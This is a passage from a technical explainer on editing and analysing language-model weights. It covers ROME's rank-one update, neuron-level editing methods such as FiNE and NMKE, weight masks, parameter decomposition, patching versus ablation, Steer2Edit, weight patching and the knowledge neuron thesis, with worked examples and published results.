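The new matrix Ŵ should minimise the same error, but with the requirement that Ŵk\* = v\*. A Lagrange multiplier Λ, which here is a vector, adds one term to the equation:

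ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V. With C = KKᵀ, this leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, so

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The requirement that Ŵk\* = v\* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

V has cancelled out of the formula, so there is no need to list the facts that the layer stores. The formula needs only C, which measures how strongly the neurons are active and how they vary together. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text. The formula also doesn't depend on the assumption about W, because the same result follows if the old values are whatever W returned before the edit.

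The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. All its rows are multiples of the same vector, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify the edited layer.

#### Where the side effects come from

Suppose a layer has two neurons and two outputs, and W and C are both the identity matrix. Before the edit, the layer returns every key unchanged. The edit should make it return (0, 1) for the key (1, 0). The new value minus the old one is (−1, 1), and the denominator of Λ is 1, so the new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

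| Key | Value before | Value after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The key (0, 1) is perpendicular to the edited key, so its value doesn't change. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited key, so it receives 60% of the change. In general, the share of the change that reaches another key k is

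share = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*

The matrix C reduces the edit's effect on patterns that are common in ordinary text. Suppose C has the diagonal entries 10 and 1, because the first neuron is usually much more active than the second, and the key to edit is (1, 1). The key (1, 0) then receives 9% of the change and (0, 1) receives 91%. If the experimenter ignored C, each would receive 50%, and the total squared disturbance across ordinary text would be three times as large. Least squares minimises only this total, not the change to each key, so a rare fact with a similar key can still change a great deal.

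#### How well ROME works

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL and compared the probabilities of the new answer and the true one:

| Method | New answer more likely | New answer more likely, reworded prompt | True answer still more likely for similar subjects |
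| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning trains the model further, here on the new statement. Limiting how far each weight could move during fine-tuning protected the model's answers about similar subjects, but the edit failed on about half of the reworded prompts. A small change to the weights therefore does not guarantee a good edit. Editing knowledge neurons, the MLP neurons that an attribution method links to a fact, mostly failed to change the answer.

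ROME has drawbacks that these scores don't measure. Fifteen volunteers rated text from the ROME-edited model as somewhat less fluent than text from the limited fine-tuning, although more consistent with the new fact. The edits also work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is" doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

ROME edits a layer chosen in advance. For the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J this is layer 6, a choice that *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) attributes to averaged causal tracing results. Researchers dispute whether causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They have also tried ROME on grammatical agreement, and the comparison of facts and grammar covers those results.

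A follow-up method, MEMIT, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It first finds the hidden state that each subject should have at the last of these layers. It then edits the layers in order, and each edit makes part of the remaining change. This lets each matrix change less than if only one layer were edited, though more matrices change.

### Edits to a few neurons

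ROME computes its key from the subject and averages it over random beginnings, which makes the key depend little on the rest of the prompt. The edit can therefore affect the answer to any question about that subject. CounterFact's test of similar subjects can't detect this because it includes no questions about other properties of the edited subject.

In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used ROME to change the actor Jean Smart's occupation to "cello teacher" in LLaMA-2. The model then gave her birthplace as a town in the Czech Republic. When they made the same edit with their own method, FiNE, it gave the correct answer, Seattle.

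FiNE comes closer to treating each neuron as an entry in the memory. For each token of the old answer, it selects the MLP neurons with the largest direct contributions to that token's logit, excluding the last few layers. This gives about 20 neurons per fact in GPT-J. It then searches for a vector to add to each selected neuron's output weights so that the model gives the new answer. Penalties discourage repeating the new answer and changing other predictions.

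In LLaMA-2, FiNE changes about 97,000 weights per fact. ROME changes 45 million, because its update covers the layer's whole output matrix, and MEMIT changes 230 million.

Changing fewer neurons doesn't necessarily reduce the total disturbance, because it spares prompts that don't use those neurons but disturbs the others more. In the two-neuron example, suppose the key to edit is (0.6, 0.8). ROME also applies 60% of the change to the key (1, 0) and 80% to (0, 1). Editing only the second neuron leaves (1, 0) unaffected, but that neuron's output weights have to change more, so (0, 1) receives 125%. The sum of the squares of these fractions rises from 1 to 1.56.

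#### Does it matter which neurons?

To find out whether the scoring helps, Pan and colleagues also ran FiNE with randomly chosen neurons. These are the results for LLaMA-2:

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | FiNE | FiNE, random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the new answer | 98.7% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Gives it when the prompt uses another name for the subject | 72.2% | 76.2% | 89.8% | 73.9% |
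| Keeps its answers about the subject's other properties | 49.1% | 45.0% | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Keeps other valid answers to the same question | 40.5% | 40.1% | 65.0% | 72.8% |

Editing random neurons instead of the ones FiNE selects inserts the new answer almost as reliably and preserves other facts about the subject nearly as well. Most of FiNE's advantage over ROME in preserving other facts therefore seems to come from editing only a few neurons, regardless of which ones. Choosing the right neurons mainly helps the new fact carry over to other names for the subject. The choice matters more in GPT-J, where editing random neurons produced the new answer only 85.6% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the selected ones.

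FiNE also made the text more repetitive than ROME did. When Pan and colleagues allowed edits to the last layers, the text became much more repetitive and the model retained less information about the subject's other properties.

Fewer than 1% of the test prompts switch to a different subject, so the tests barely cover what may be FiNE's main weakness. If FiNE selects a neuron because that neuron promotes "India", changing the neuron's output could affect every person and place that the model links with India. FiNE's scores for preserving facts therefore can't be compared with ROME's on CounterFact, where the test prompts are about other subjects.

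#### Thousands of edits

Small side effects accumulate over a series of edits. If each edit moves an unrelated value by 1% of its length in a random direction, 2,000 edits move it by about 45%. *Edit Less, Achieve More* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces NMKE, a method designed for such a series. NMKE applies AlphaEdit's update only to selected neurons. AlphaEdit is a variant of ROME and MEMIT designed to avoid changing the outputs for old keys.

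To choose the neurons, Liu and colleagues amplify each neuron's contribution and measure how much the target answer's log probability rises. They select neurons that raise it on many of the prompts ("knowledge-general") and neurons that raise it a lot on at least one ("knowledge-specific"). The mask includes more neurons when the entropy of the scores is high, meaning the scores are spread evenly over many neurons.

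The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on a set of factual questions. The first number in each cell is how often the model gives the new answer, and the second is how often unrelated answers stay the same:

| Method | After 10 edits | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 96% / 64% | 10% / 3% | 2% / 2% | 1% / 2% |
| MEMIT | 98% / 89% | 6% / 1% | 4% / 3% | 3% / 3% |
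| AlphaEdit | 99% / 97% | 99% / 86% | 93% / 58% | 32% / 6% |
| NMKE | 93% / 95% | 95% / 86% | 95% / 77% | 94% / 71% |

NMKE is slightly worse than AlphaEdit after ten edits and far better after 2,000. It also preserves more of the model's general ability. After 1,500 edits with AlphaEdit, the model scored zero on tests of arithmetic word problems and programming. After 5,000 with NMKE, it still scored 59% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. But NMKE only slows the damage. On CounterFact, just 38% of unrelated answers stayed the same after 2,000 edits.

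NMKE's masks are also much larger than FiNE's selections. When Liu and colleagues compared ways of choosing neurons, the mask included 30% to 40% of a layer's neurons as knowledge-general and 20% to 30% as knowledge-specific, with some overlap. Leaving the remaining neurons unchanged still helped preserve unrelated answers. After 2,000 edits, NMKE preserved 74% of them, compared with 19% for a version that scaled each neuron's update by its score instead of setting some updates to zero.

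### Masks over individual weights

A weight mask only keeps or deletes weights, whereas ROME, FiNE and NMKE give them new values. A mask is therefore more useful for finding the part of a network that performs a function than for teaching the network something new. It can also remove one of a neuron's connections and keep the others.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, find a subnetwork by freezing a trained network's weights and learning whether to keep (1) or remove (0) each one. Each weight starts with a 90% probability of being kept. Training on one part of the network's task adjusts these probabilities, and a penalty lowers them for weights that part doesn't need. The forward pass uses only zeros and ones, because values in between would rescale the weights and could create a new function. The backward pass uses the gradient of a smooth approximation.

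Researchers can test a subnetwork in the same ways as a circuit, by running it alone or by inverting the mask to delete it and keep everything else.

Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM to add two separate pairs of numbers. A mask for the first pair left a subnetwork that got 100% of the first sums right and 1% of the second. With the mask inverted, the scores were 2% and 100%. The network had learned addition twice, with separate weights for each pair. Some agreement studies found shared components instead, but this result suggests that networks don't automatically reuse weights when two tasks follow the same rule.

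#### Subnetworks for agreement and reflexives

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used weight masks to study subject-verb agreement in BERT-Small, a four-layer version of BERT. They trained the model to find the odd one out among four sentences. In the singular version of the task, three sentences have a singular subject with a singular verb, as in "the farmer near the parent is old", and in the fourth the subject and verb don't agree. A model could solve this by checking the number of the subject and of the verb separately, or by learning the correct combination as a single pattern.

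For each check, they searched for a subnetwork that could do it alone. To make the mask gradually become all-or-nothing, they gave each weight an adjustable number s and multiplied the weight by

m = σ(βs)

As training raises β to 200, m approaches 0 for negative s and 1 for positive s.

If the model keeps the two checks separate, deleting the subject subnetwork should hurt performance more on examples with the wrong subject than on examples with the wrong verb. It did, but the corresponding difference for the verb subnetwork was not statistically significant. For reflexives, as in "the consultant that the chef loves disguised himself", the expected difference was significant for both the pronoun and the noun it refers to. Models that had learned general English before the odd-one-out task showed the pattern more reliably.

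The deletion tests are essential because a mask can also find a working subnetwork in a network with random weights. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this, but deleting those subnetworks from random versions of BERT-Small often had the opposite of the expected effect.

Even the deletion results warrant caution. Lepori and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the largest expected difference on validation data, then reused them for the random networks. This may have favoured the trained networks. The subject was also always the second word, so the "subject" subnetwork might only detect whether the second word is singular or plural.

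The subnetworks varied widely in size. For singular subjects, in models without general training in English, they contained between 2.5% and 21% of the 12.8 million weights that the mask covered. In one model with that training, three searches for the same function kept about 60,000, 840,000 and 620,000 weights. The number of weights a mask keeps is therefore not a reliable measure of how many the function needs.

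### Splitting the weights into parts

A mask can only keep or remove each weight as a whole, but a mechanism may use part of the value of many weights. Parameter decomposition instead writes the weights as a sum of parts, with the aim that the model needs only a few of them for any one input.

Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025 as Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, APD trains a set of components that add up to the original network, and uses only those with the highest attributions on each example. Each component is as large as the whole network, so the method is very expensive. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it cheaper by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

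W ≈ u₁r₁ᵀ + u₂r₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent responds to one input direction, r, and writes one output direction, u. In the two-neuron example, the original matrix is the sum of one subcomponent that turns (1, 0) into (1, 0) and another that turns (0, 1) into (0, 1). Only the first responds to the key (1, 0), and replacing its output direction with (0, 1) gives the same matrix as the ROME edit. ROME constructs a rank-one change, whereas decomposition tries to find the rank-one pieces that the model already uses.

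#### A whole language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed all 24 attention and MLP weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into subcomponents in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026). They trained a second network to predict each subcomponent's importance at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Setting a subcomponent with importance 0 to any strength between 0 and 1 should leave the model's output unchanged, while a subcomponent with importance 1 has to stay at full strength.

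This has to hold when any combination of unimportant subcomponents is removed, not just when all of them are. Suppose one subcomponent raises the gap between "are" and "is" by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the gap unchanged, so a test that only removes everything outside the circuit could miss them. Removing either one alone changes the gap, so both count as important. Testing every combination is infeasible, so the method, called VPD, uses gradients to search for the most damaging combinations and trains the decomposition to withstand them. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that ordinary weight masks would pass such a test, because their training never includes partial removals.

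The decomposition had about 10,000 active subcomponents, and the model needed an average of 205 of them (2.1%) at each token. But keeping only the important subcomponents raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold for importance. The original model had reached that level after about a tenth of its training. The decomposition also failed under a more thorough search for combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal damaged the model. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so removing these subcomponents could completely change the output.

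How small a circuit looks also depends on how strict the test is. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the model closes the bracket in "< u , v >". When they removed everything outside the circuit, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict the closing bracket, but this circuit failed completely against damaging combinations. A circuit trained to withstand such combinations had 162 subcomponents, for a similar prediction earlier in the same text. The small circuit still contained important parts, since removing two of its subcomponents from the full model cut the closing bracket's probability from 55% to 5%.

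#### Editing a part by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues then edited the model by changing one subcomponent, which responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley face, and hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They replaced its output direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared this manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a low-rank addition to a weight matrix. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both close to emoticons and in other text. With ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects close to emoticons but more elsewhere. The manual edit may be useful when examples are scarce, though they say they deliberately picked a behaviour with a few dedicated subcomponents.

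Other researchers have since applied related methods to much larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes models with up to 8 billion parameters, using an average of 32 active components. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) covers models up to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. It rewrites weight matrices as units that each have few input and output connections. This resembles the weight-sparse transformers described earlier, but it starts from an existing model. At the same level of accuracy, its circuits offered a better balance of size and quality than those from learned sparse replacements. One version needs only the model's weights and no text.

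## How does changing an activation differ from changing a weight?

Some changes to a neuron's activation have an exact equivalent in the weights. A neuron adds n(x)w to the residual stream, where n(x) is its activation on input x and w is its output vector. Setting n to zero on every input therefore gives the same model as setting w to zero. Fixing n at a constant c, as mean ablation does, is equivalent to setting w to zero and adding cw to the layer's bias, a vector that the layer adds to every output. Llama's MLP layers have no bias, so an experimenter would need to add one. Adding the same steering vector at every token is also equivalent to changing a bias.

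Changing a neuron's activation at one token in one sentence has no equivalent weight edit, because editing the neuron's output weights alters its contribution wherever else it is active. Even ROME's edits also change the output for activation patterns similar to the one targeted.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 at plural subjects and 0.5 at every other word, and an output weight of 0.4 towards "are". It then adds 1.2 to the agreement gap at plural subjects and 0.2 elsewhere. Suppose also that one of its inputs is 5 at plural subjects and 0 at other words, with an input weight of 0.5. This input supplies 2.5 of the 3, and the remaining 0.5 is present at every word. An experimenter who wants to change the verb after "The keys" has several options:

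| Change | Contribution at "keys" in this prompt | At plural subjects in other prompts | At other words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Set the activation to zero at "keys" | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Copy in the activation from "The key" | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Set the output weight to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the input weight to zero | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At "keys", zeroing the activation and zeroing the output weight have the same effect on the gap. They differ mainly in their effects on other text, which a test on this prompt alone would miss. Zeroing the input weight is like permanent activation patching, because it removes the difference between singular and plural but keeps the 0.2 that the neuron contributes everywhere.

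Changing an input weight also has different side effects from changing output weights. If the neuron promotes "they" as well as "are", an experimenter can remove only the part of its output vector that points towards "are". Changing an input weight affects both words, because it changes the neuron's activation and therefore its whole output. However, it has no effect on prompts where that input is zero.

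### Masks over neurons and masks over weights

Deleting a neuron has the same effect as deleting all its output weights, so any mask over neurons is equivalent to a mask over weights. A weight mask can also remove single connections, so a search over weight masks is more likely to find a subnetwork that performs a task. But success is less informative, because a search over millions of weights may create the ability instead of finding it in the model.

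Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, studied this trade-off in BERT. They looked for subnetworks that, with a small classifier trained on top, could label parts of speech, parse the dependencies between words and recognise names. They selected each subnetwork with a mask, in which one entry could cover a whole weight matrix, one neuron's weights or a single weight. They measured a mask's complexity as one bit per entry, and compared masks with an ordinary probe with one hidden layer.

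A mask with only 72 entries, one for each matrix, was enough for high accuracy on parts of speech and parsing. The ordinary probe did much worse on these tasks once its complexity fell to about 20,000 bits. The next table compares neuron masks with the full-sized probe, on the trained BERT and on a version with random weights:

| Task | Neuron mask, trained | Ordinary probe, trained | Neuron mask, random | Ordinary probe, random |
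| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 90.3 | 71.5 | 69.2 |
| Parsing | 86.9 | 76.7 | 39.8 | 42.8 |
| Names | 87.9 | 84.8 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

A good probe scores high on the trained model and low on a random one. Neuron masks do better on both measures for parsing and names, but on parts of speech they also score slightly higher on the random model. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same method with masks over weights. Both kinds of mask still need the deletion tests described earlier.

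### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Activation patching and weight ablation often give different answers about the same component. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, explains why with a simplified model, in which each component adds a fixed vector scaled by its activation and the gap depends linearly on the total. Let a(x) be a component's activation on prompt x, and let β be the amount that each unit of activation adds to the gap. Then

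change from patching in the value from x′ = β × [a(x′) − a(x)]

change from ablation = −β × a(x)

The effect of patching a component depends on how much its activation differs between two prompts, while the effect of ablating it depends on its activation on one prompt. For the neuron with an activation of 3 on the plural prompt and 0.5 on the singular prompt, patching the plural value into the singular prompt raises the gap by 1.0. Ablating the neuron on the singular prompt lowers the gap by 0.2.

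Patching a component can therefore flip the verb even if ablating it does not. Khemais proves this with a set of redundant components, which can be as small as two. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1 on the plural prompt and −0.5 on the singular one, each unit of activation adds 1 to the gap, and nothing else contributes. The gap is then 2 on the plural prompt and −1 on the singular one.

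| Change on the singular prompt | Gap | Preferred verb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −1 | is |
| Copy in one neuron's plural activation | 0.5 | are |
| Delete one neuron's output weights | −0.5 | is |
| Delete both neurons' output weights | 0 | neither |

Patching either neuron flips the verb, but deleting either one doesn't. The same can happen with any larger number of neurons. Neither neuron becomes more active when the other is deleted, so an ablation can have a weak effect even when no backup components compensate for it.

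The result depends partly on the choice of measure. Deleting one neuron halves the gap, which would give a necessity score of 50% but leave accuracy unchanged. A neuron that is active only after plural subjects, such as neuron 1160 in pythia-1b, is a harder case. Deleting it on a singular prompt does almost nothing, even by the most sensitive measure, but patching in its plural value can have a large effect. Testing both prompts solves this problem, because deletion and patching remove nearly the same amount on the plural prompt.

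Khemais presents the disagreement as a difference between editing activations and editing weights, but it really comes from the replacement value. The same paper proves that for a single component, the two kinds of edit are interchangeable. Let c be the component's activation vector, W its output matrix and P a projection onto the directions to remove. Then

W[(I − P)c] = [W(I − P)]c

The left side removes the directions from the activation, and the right side removes them from the weights. Every later part of the network receives the same input either way. In five small transformers, the outputs after the two edits never differed by more than 0.000008 logits, which is rounding error. So zeroing a neuron's activation on every input would give results that differ from patching by exactly as much as deleting its weights does.

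#### Tests in trained models

Khemais trained the small transformers on a lookup task. Each prompt lists pairs of keys and values, then gives a marker and a key. The marker determines whether the network should take the key literally or decode it first. In one of these networks, patching the output of the first MLP layer flipped the answer in 85% of cases. Ablating the weights that produce that output still left 57% of the answers correct.

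A larger test comes from Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, which uses Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and the task of choosing the right name. For each of five pairs of sentences, a search chose six attention heads or MLP layers to patch, so as to move the model's preference between the two names as far as possible towards its preference on the other sentence. Khemais then set the same six components to zero on both sentences:

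| Names in the sentences | Difference restored by patching | Difference left after zeroing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mary and John | 100% | 25% |
| Alice and Bob | 96% | 22% |
| Sarah and Tom | 100% | 17% |
| Anna and Mike | 100% | 76% |
| Lucy and Sam | 67% | 40% |

For Anna and Mike, six components were enough to change the preference completely, but with those six removed, the model could still mostly tell the sentences apart. Other components must have carried much of the same information. The search selected components that work well when patched, so it may have missed sets that would do more damage when removed.

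#### Several changes at once

The exact match between activation edits and weight edits holds for one component at a time. Deleting a head's output weights changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, so the MLP's activations change too. If an experimenter uses activations recorded before the edit to estimate the effect of removing both the head and the MLP, the estimate won't match the edited model. On three of the five Qwen pairs, Khemais removed one head and one MLP layer, separately and then together. The joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 7%, 12% and 33% of their combined size.

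Removing more directions from the weights can reverse the effect of an edit. In one of the lookup networks, removing a single direction from one head's output weights made the network decode 93% of the keys that it should have taken literally. When Khemais also removed directions from the MLP in the same layer, the network took literally 98% of the keys that it should have decoded. In both cases it still handled at least 96% of the other keys correctly.

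The larger ablation removed both the contrast between the two kinds of prompt and a level they shared, which helps explain this reversal. If it had removed only the contrast, the network would have decoded every key, with a typical margin of 4.2 logits. The shared level was typically 6.3 logits, so removing it as well was enough to reverse the margin.

### Small changes to the input, the weights or the output

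Ablation removes something completely, whereas fine-tuning and steering usually make many small changes. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared the two for changes small enough that a linear approximation works. Let x be the input to an MLP layer, V and W its matrices of input and output weights, and n = g(Vx) its activations. With g′ as the slope of g, and multiplying entry by entry, the change in the layer's output is approximately

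steering, x → x + Δx: W[g′(Vx) · VΔx]

fine-tuning, V → V + ΔV and W → W + ΔW: W[g′(Vx) · (ΔV)x] + (ΔW)n

Gated MLPs have two matrices of input weights, so each bracket contains two terms instead of one. The last term, (ΔW)n, is the same in both kinds of MLP. Steering before the layer has no equivalent term, because it can change how active each neuron is but not the vector the neuron writes per unit of activation.

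In the running example, reducing the output weight from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers the neuron's contribution by 0.3 at plural subjects and by 0.05 elsewhere. Steering after the MLP can reproduce this only if the added vector depends on the activations, because a constant vector would lower the gap by the same amount at every word.

The terms other than (ΔW)n don't match exactly between the two formulas, although Adila and colleagues describe (ΔW)n as the only difference. Changing one neuron's input weights affects that neuron alone, while shifting the layer's input affects almost every neuron in the layer. MLP layers usually have several times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, so in general no single shift can reproduce an arbitrary change to the input weights.

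Steering just after the MLP is also limited, because it can adjust only what the MLP adds, not what attention and earlier layers have already put in the residual stream. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the whole residual stream after the layer. Adila and colleagues therefore steer the whole residual stream after every layer, using a small trained function of the stream's current value. On average over six tasks, this came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning while training at most 0.04% as many parameters. The change is minimal only in the number of trained parameters, since it can move every coordinate of the residual stream at every layer and token.

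#### Do the two kinds of change complement each other?

Adila and colleagues also argue that steering and fine-tuning can do more together than either can alone. Suppose a layer outputs x + F(x), where x is the residual stream and F(x) is what the MLP adds to it. x and F(x) lie along the same line, and the goal is to output 2x + F(x). Fine-tuning the output weights can rescale F(x) but can't change x. Linear steering after the layer can double the output, but this gives 2x + 2F(x). Combining them, by halving the output weights and then doubling the layer's output, gives 2x + F(x).

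Weight changes and steering tend to learn the same thing when trained together. To prevent this, Adila and colleagues forced the two to write in perpendicular directions. Across three models and three datasets, the combination scored higher than either method alone in six of the nine cases.

A fairer comparison is with a larger version of LoRA, which trained slightly more parameters than the combination. The combination scored 0.1 to 0.6 points higher in five cases, tied in one and scored lower in three, once by 5.0 points. The algebraic argument for combining the two is sound, but these results are weak evidence that combining them makes much difference in practice.

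### Turning a steering direction into weight edits

A steering vector can also guide a permanent edit. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) take the difference between a layer's average output on responses that show a behaviour and its average output on responses that don't. They use this vector to decide which attention heads and MLP neurons to edit and by how much, instead of adding it to the residual stream.

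Each component gets a score s, which is the cosine of the angle between v and the component's average output. A score near 1 means that the component usually pushes towards v, and a score near −1 means that it pushes against v. The size of the edit is

size = max(|s| − ρα, 0) / [ρ(1 − α)]

Components with scores closer to zero than ρα stay as they are. The settings ρ and α control the overall amount of editing and how many components it affects. For an MLP neuron with a positive average activation, the edit adds v, scaled to this length, to the neuron's output vector. For a head, the edit adds a rank-one matrix to the output matrix. This edit has the largest effect on inputs where the head already has a strong effect along v.

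Suppose v points towards singular verbs, and the neuron with activations of 3 and 0.5 has a score of −0.6. With ρ = 1 and α = 0.2, the edit has size (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5. It moves the layer's output along v by 1.5 at plural subjects and by 0.25 elsewhere, because its effect grows with the neuron's activation. The weight edit is more selective here than an ordinary steering vector, which would move the output by the same amount at every word.

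Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit's weight edits with three steering methods, at settings where the model did equally well on unrelated tasks. On average, the edits beat the best steering method by 17.2% at refusing harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, 9.8% at preferring true answers, and 12.2% at shortening the model's reasoning. Two of the three steering methods change only one layer, while Steer2Edit can change all of them, so part of the advantage may come from where the changes are rather than from editing weights.

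The best edits for refusals and truthfulness mostly changed a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning changed many MLP neurons across the network. This is only indirect evidence about which components produce each behaviour, because the scores measure how well a component's output aligns with v, and that output may not affect later layers.

### Does a component create a signal or pass it on?

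Patching a component's activation can change a behaviour even if the component only relays information from somewhere else. Suppose that fine-tuning teaches a neuron to detect a request for capital letters, and that an attention head with unchanged weights copies the neuron's signal to later positions. An experimenter can copy either component's activation or its weights from the fine-tuned model into the original one, one component at a time:

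| Component | Copying its activation restores the signal | Copying its weights restores the signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron, changed by fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Head, unchanged by fine-tuning | Yes | No |

Copying the head's activation works because that activation already contains the neuron's signal, but copying the head's weights does nothing because they are the same in both models.

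Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, use this difference to look for the source of an ability. They give a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same prompt, then replace one component's weights in the base model with those from the tuned one. Let F be a measure of how strongly a model represents the instruction. The component's score is the average over prompts of

[F(base with the component's tuned weights) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

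A score of 1 means that the component's weights alone account for the whole difference. To calculate F, Sun and colleagues first find the direction in which an instruction moves the tuned model's residual stream at one layer and position. They then measure how closely a model's residual stream there matches that direction. They use this measure instead of the output because following an instruction affects the whole response, not just one word. For comparison, they also use the same formula with a version of activation patching that copies the component's activation instead of its weights.

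#### Where the rankings differ

In tests on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with an instruction to write in capital letters, activation patching tended to select attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, whereas weight patching tended to select neurons in the early layers.

Sun and colleagues then ablated a few of the heads selected by activation patching, which badly damaged performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model helped little. Restoring the early neurons selected by weight patching helped much more, and ablating them also did more damage. This fits the idea that the neurons create a signal and the heads collect and pass it on. The restoration result is somewhat expected, however, because weight patching selects components by how well they restore the signal.

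Tracing the signal backwards gives more independent support. Sun and colleagues estimated which neurons supply the input to each of the 20 heads ranked highest by activation patching. On average, weight patching had also found 51% of these neurons. The average over six kinds of instruction was 35%, so weight patching had not found many of the neurons that supply the heads.

Testing every neuron this way took about 20 days of computing in a 13-billion-parameter model, while a gradient estimate took 28 seconds. The estimate multiplies the difference in each weight between the two models by the rate at which F changes with that weight, much as attribution patching does for activations. However, only 49% of its 1,000 top-ranked neurons matched those from the full test, compared with 80% in the 3-billion-parameter model.

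#### Different weights at different words

Weight patching changes a component at every token, so it can't show where in a sentence the new weights matter. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) solves this by switching between the weights of the original and fine-tuned models while processing a sentence. For example, the method can use the fine-tuned weights at an actor's name and the original weights at every other word, which no single set of fixed weights could do.

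One argument is that patching the residual stream can't distinguish retrieving a fact from passing it along, because it overwrites everything that earlier layers have put there. Swapping weights keeps those layers' results and changes only what the model does with them.

To test the method, they fine-tuned four models on invented facts, such as which actors appeared together in a made-up film. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the new knowledge, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. In some cases, the new weights at one of the two positions were enough to produce the answer, yet removing them from that position could leave the answer unchanged, as with the two redundant neurons.

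#### What a pair of models can't reveal

Both methods need two models with the same architecture, one of which has an ability that the other lacks or has only weakly. They find the weights that account for this difference, which aren't necessarily all the weights that the ability depends on. If fine-tuning only amplifies a signal that the base model already computes, weight patching identifies the weights that amplify the signal rather than those that compute it. Like other single-component tests, weight patching can miss two changes that have an effect only when made together.

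Sun and colleagues add that what counts as a "source" depends on the size of the pieces they swap, so a neuron they identify may not be the signal's origin. They also left out most of the instructions in their benchmark because the directions they found for those instructions were too weak to use.

Subject-verb agreement is especially hard to study this way because base models already get it right. The difference F(tuned) − F(base) would be close to zero, so a component would have almost nothing to restore. Two checkpoints from Pythia's training, one from before the model learned agreement and one from after, would provide a substantial difference. But nearly every weight changes between them, and a neuron from the later checkpoint might not work in the earlier one, because the other components there don't yet supply the input it needs or use its output.

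## Are facts and grammar held in the same neurons?

Most of the weight edits described so far change facts, such as where the Space Needle is, while most of the activation experiments change grammar. If the same neurons held both, an edit to one could easily damage the other. This debate began in 2021, when researchers proposed that a handful of neurons express each fact.

### The knowledge neuron thesis

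According to the knowledge neuron thesis, a language model recalls facts through its MLP layers, which work like the key-value memories described earlier, and each fact depends on a few neurons. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) introduced the term "knowledge neuron". Dai, Dong and colleagues asked a version of BERT, with 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons each, to fill in blanks, such as the last word of "The capital of Ireland is Dublin".

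Their search for a fact's neurons has four steps:

1. Express the fact in several different prompts, about nine on average.
2. For each prompt, use integrated gradients, starting from an activation of zero, to estimate how much each neuron at the position of the blank raises the right answer's probability.
3. Keep the neurons that score at least 20% as high as the best one.
4. Of these, keep the ones that most of the prompts have in common. The cutoff starts at 70% of prompts and moves up or down until a fact has two to five neurons on average.

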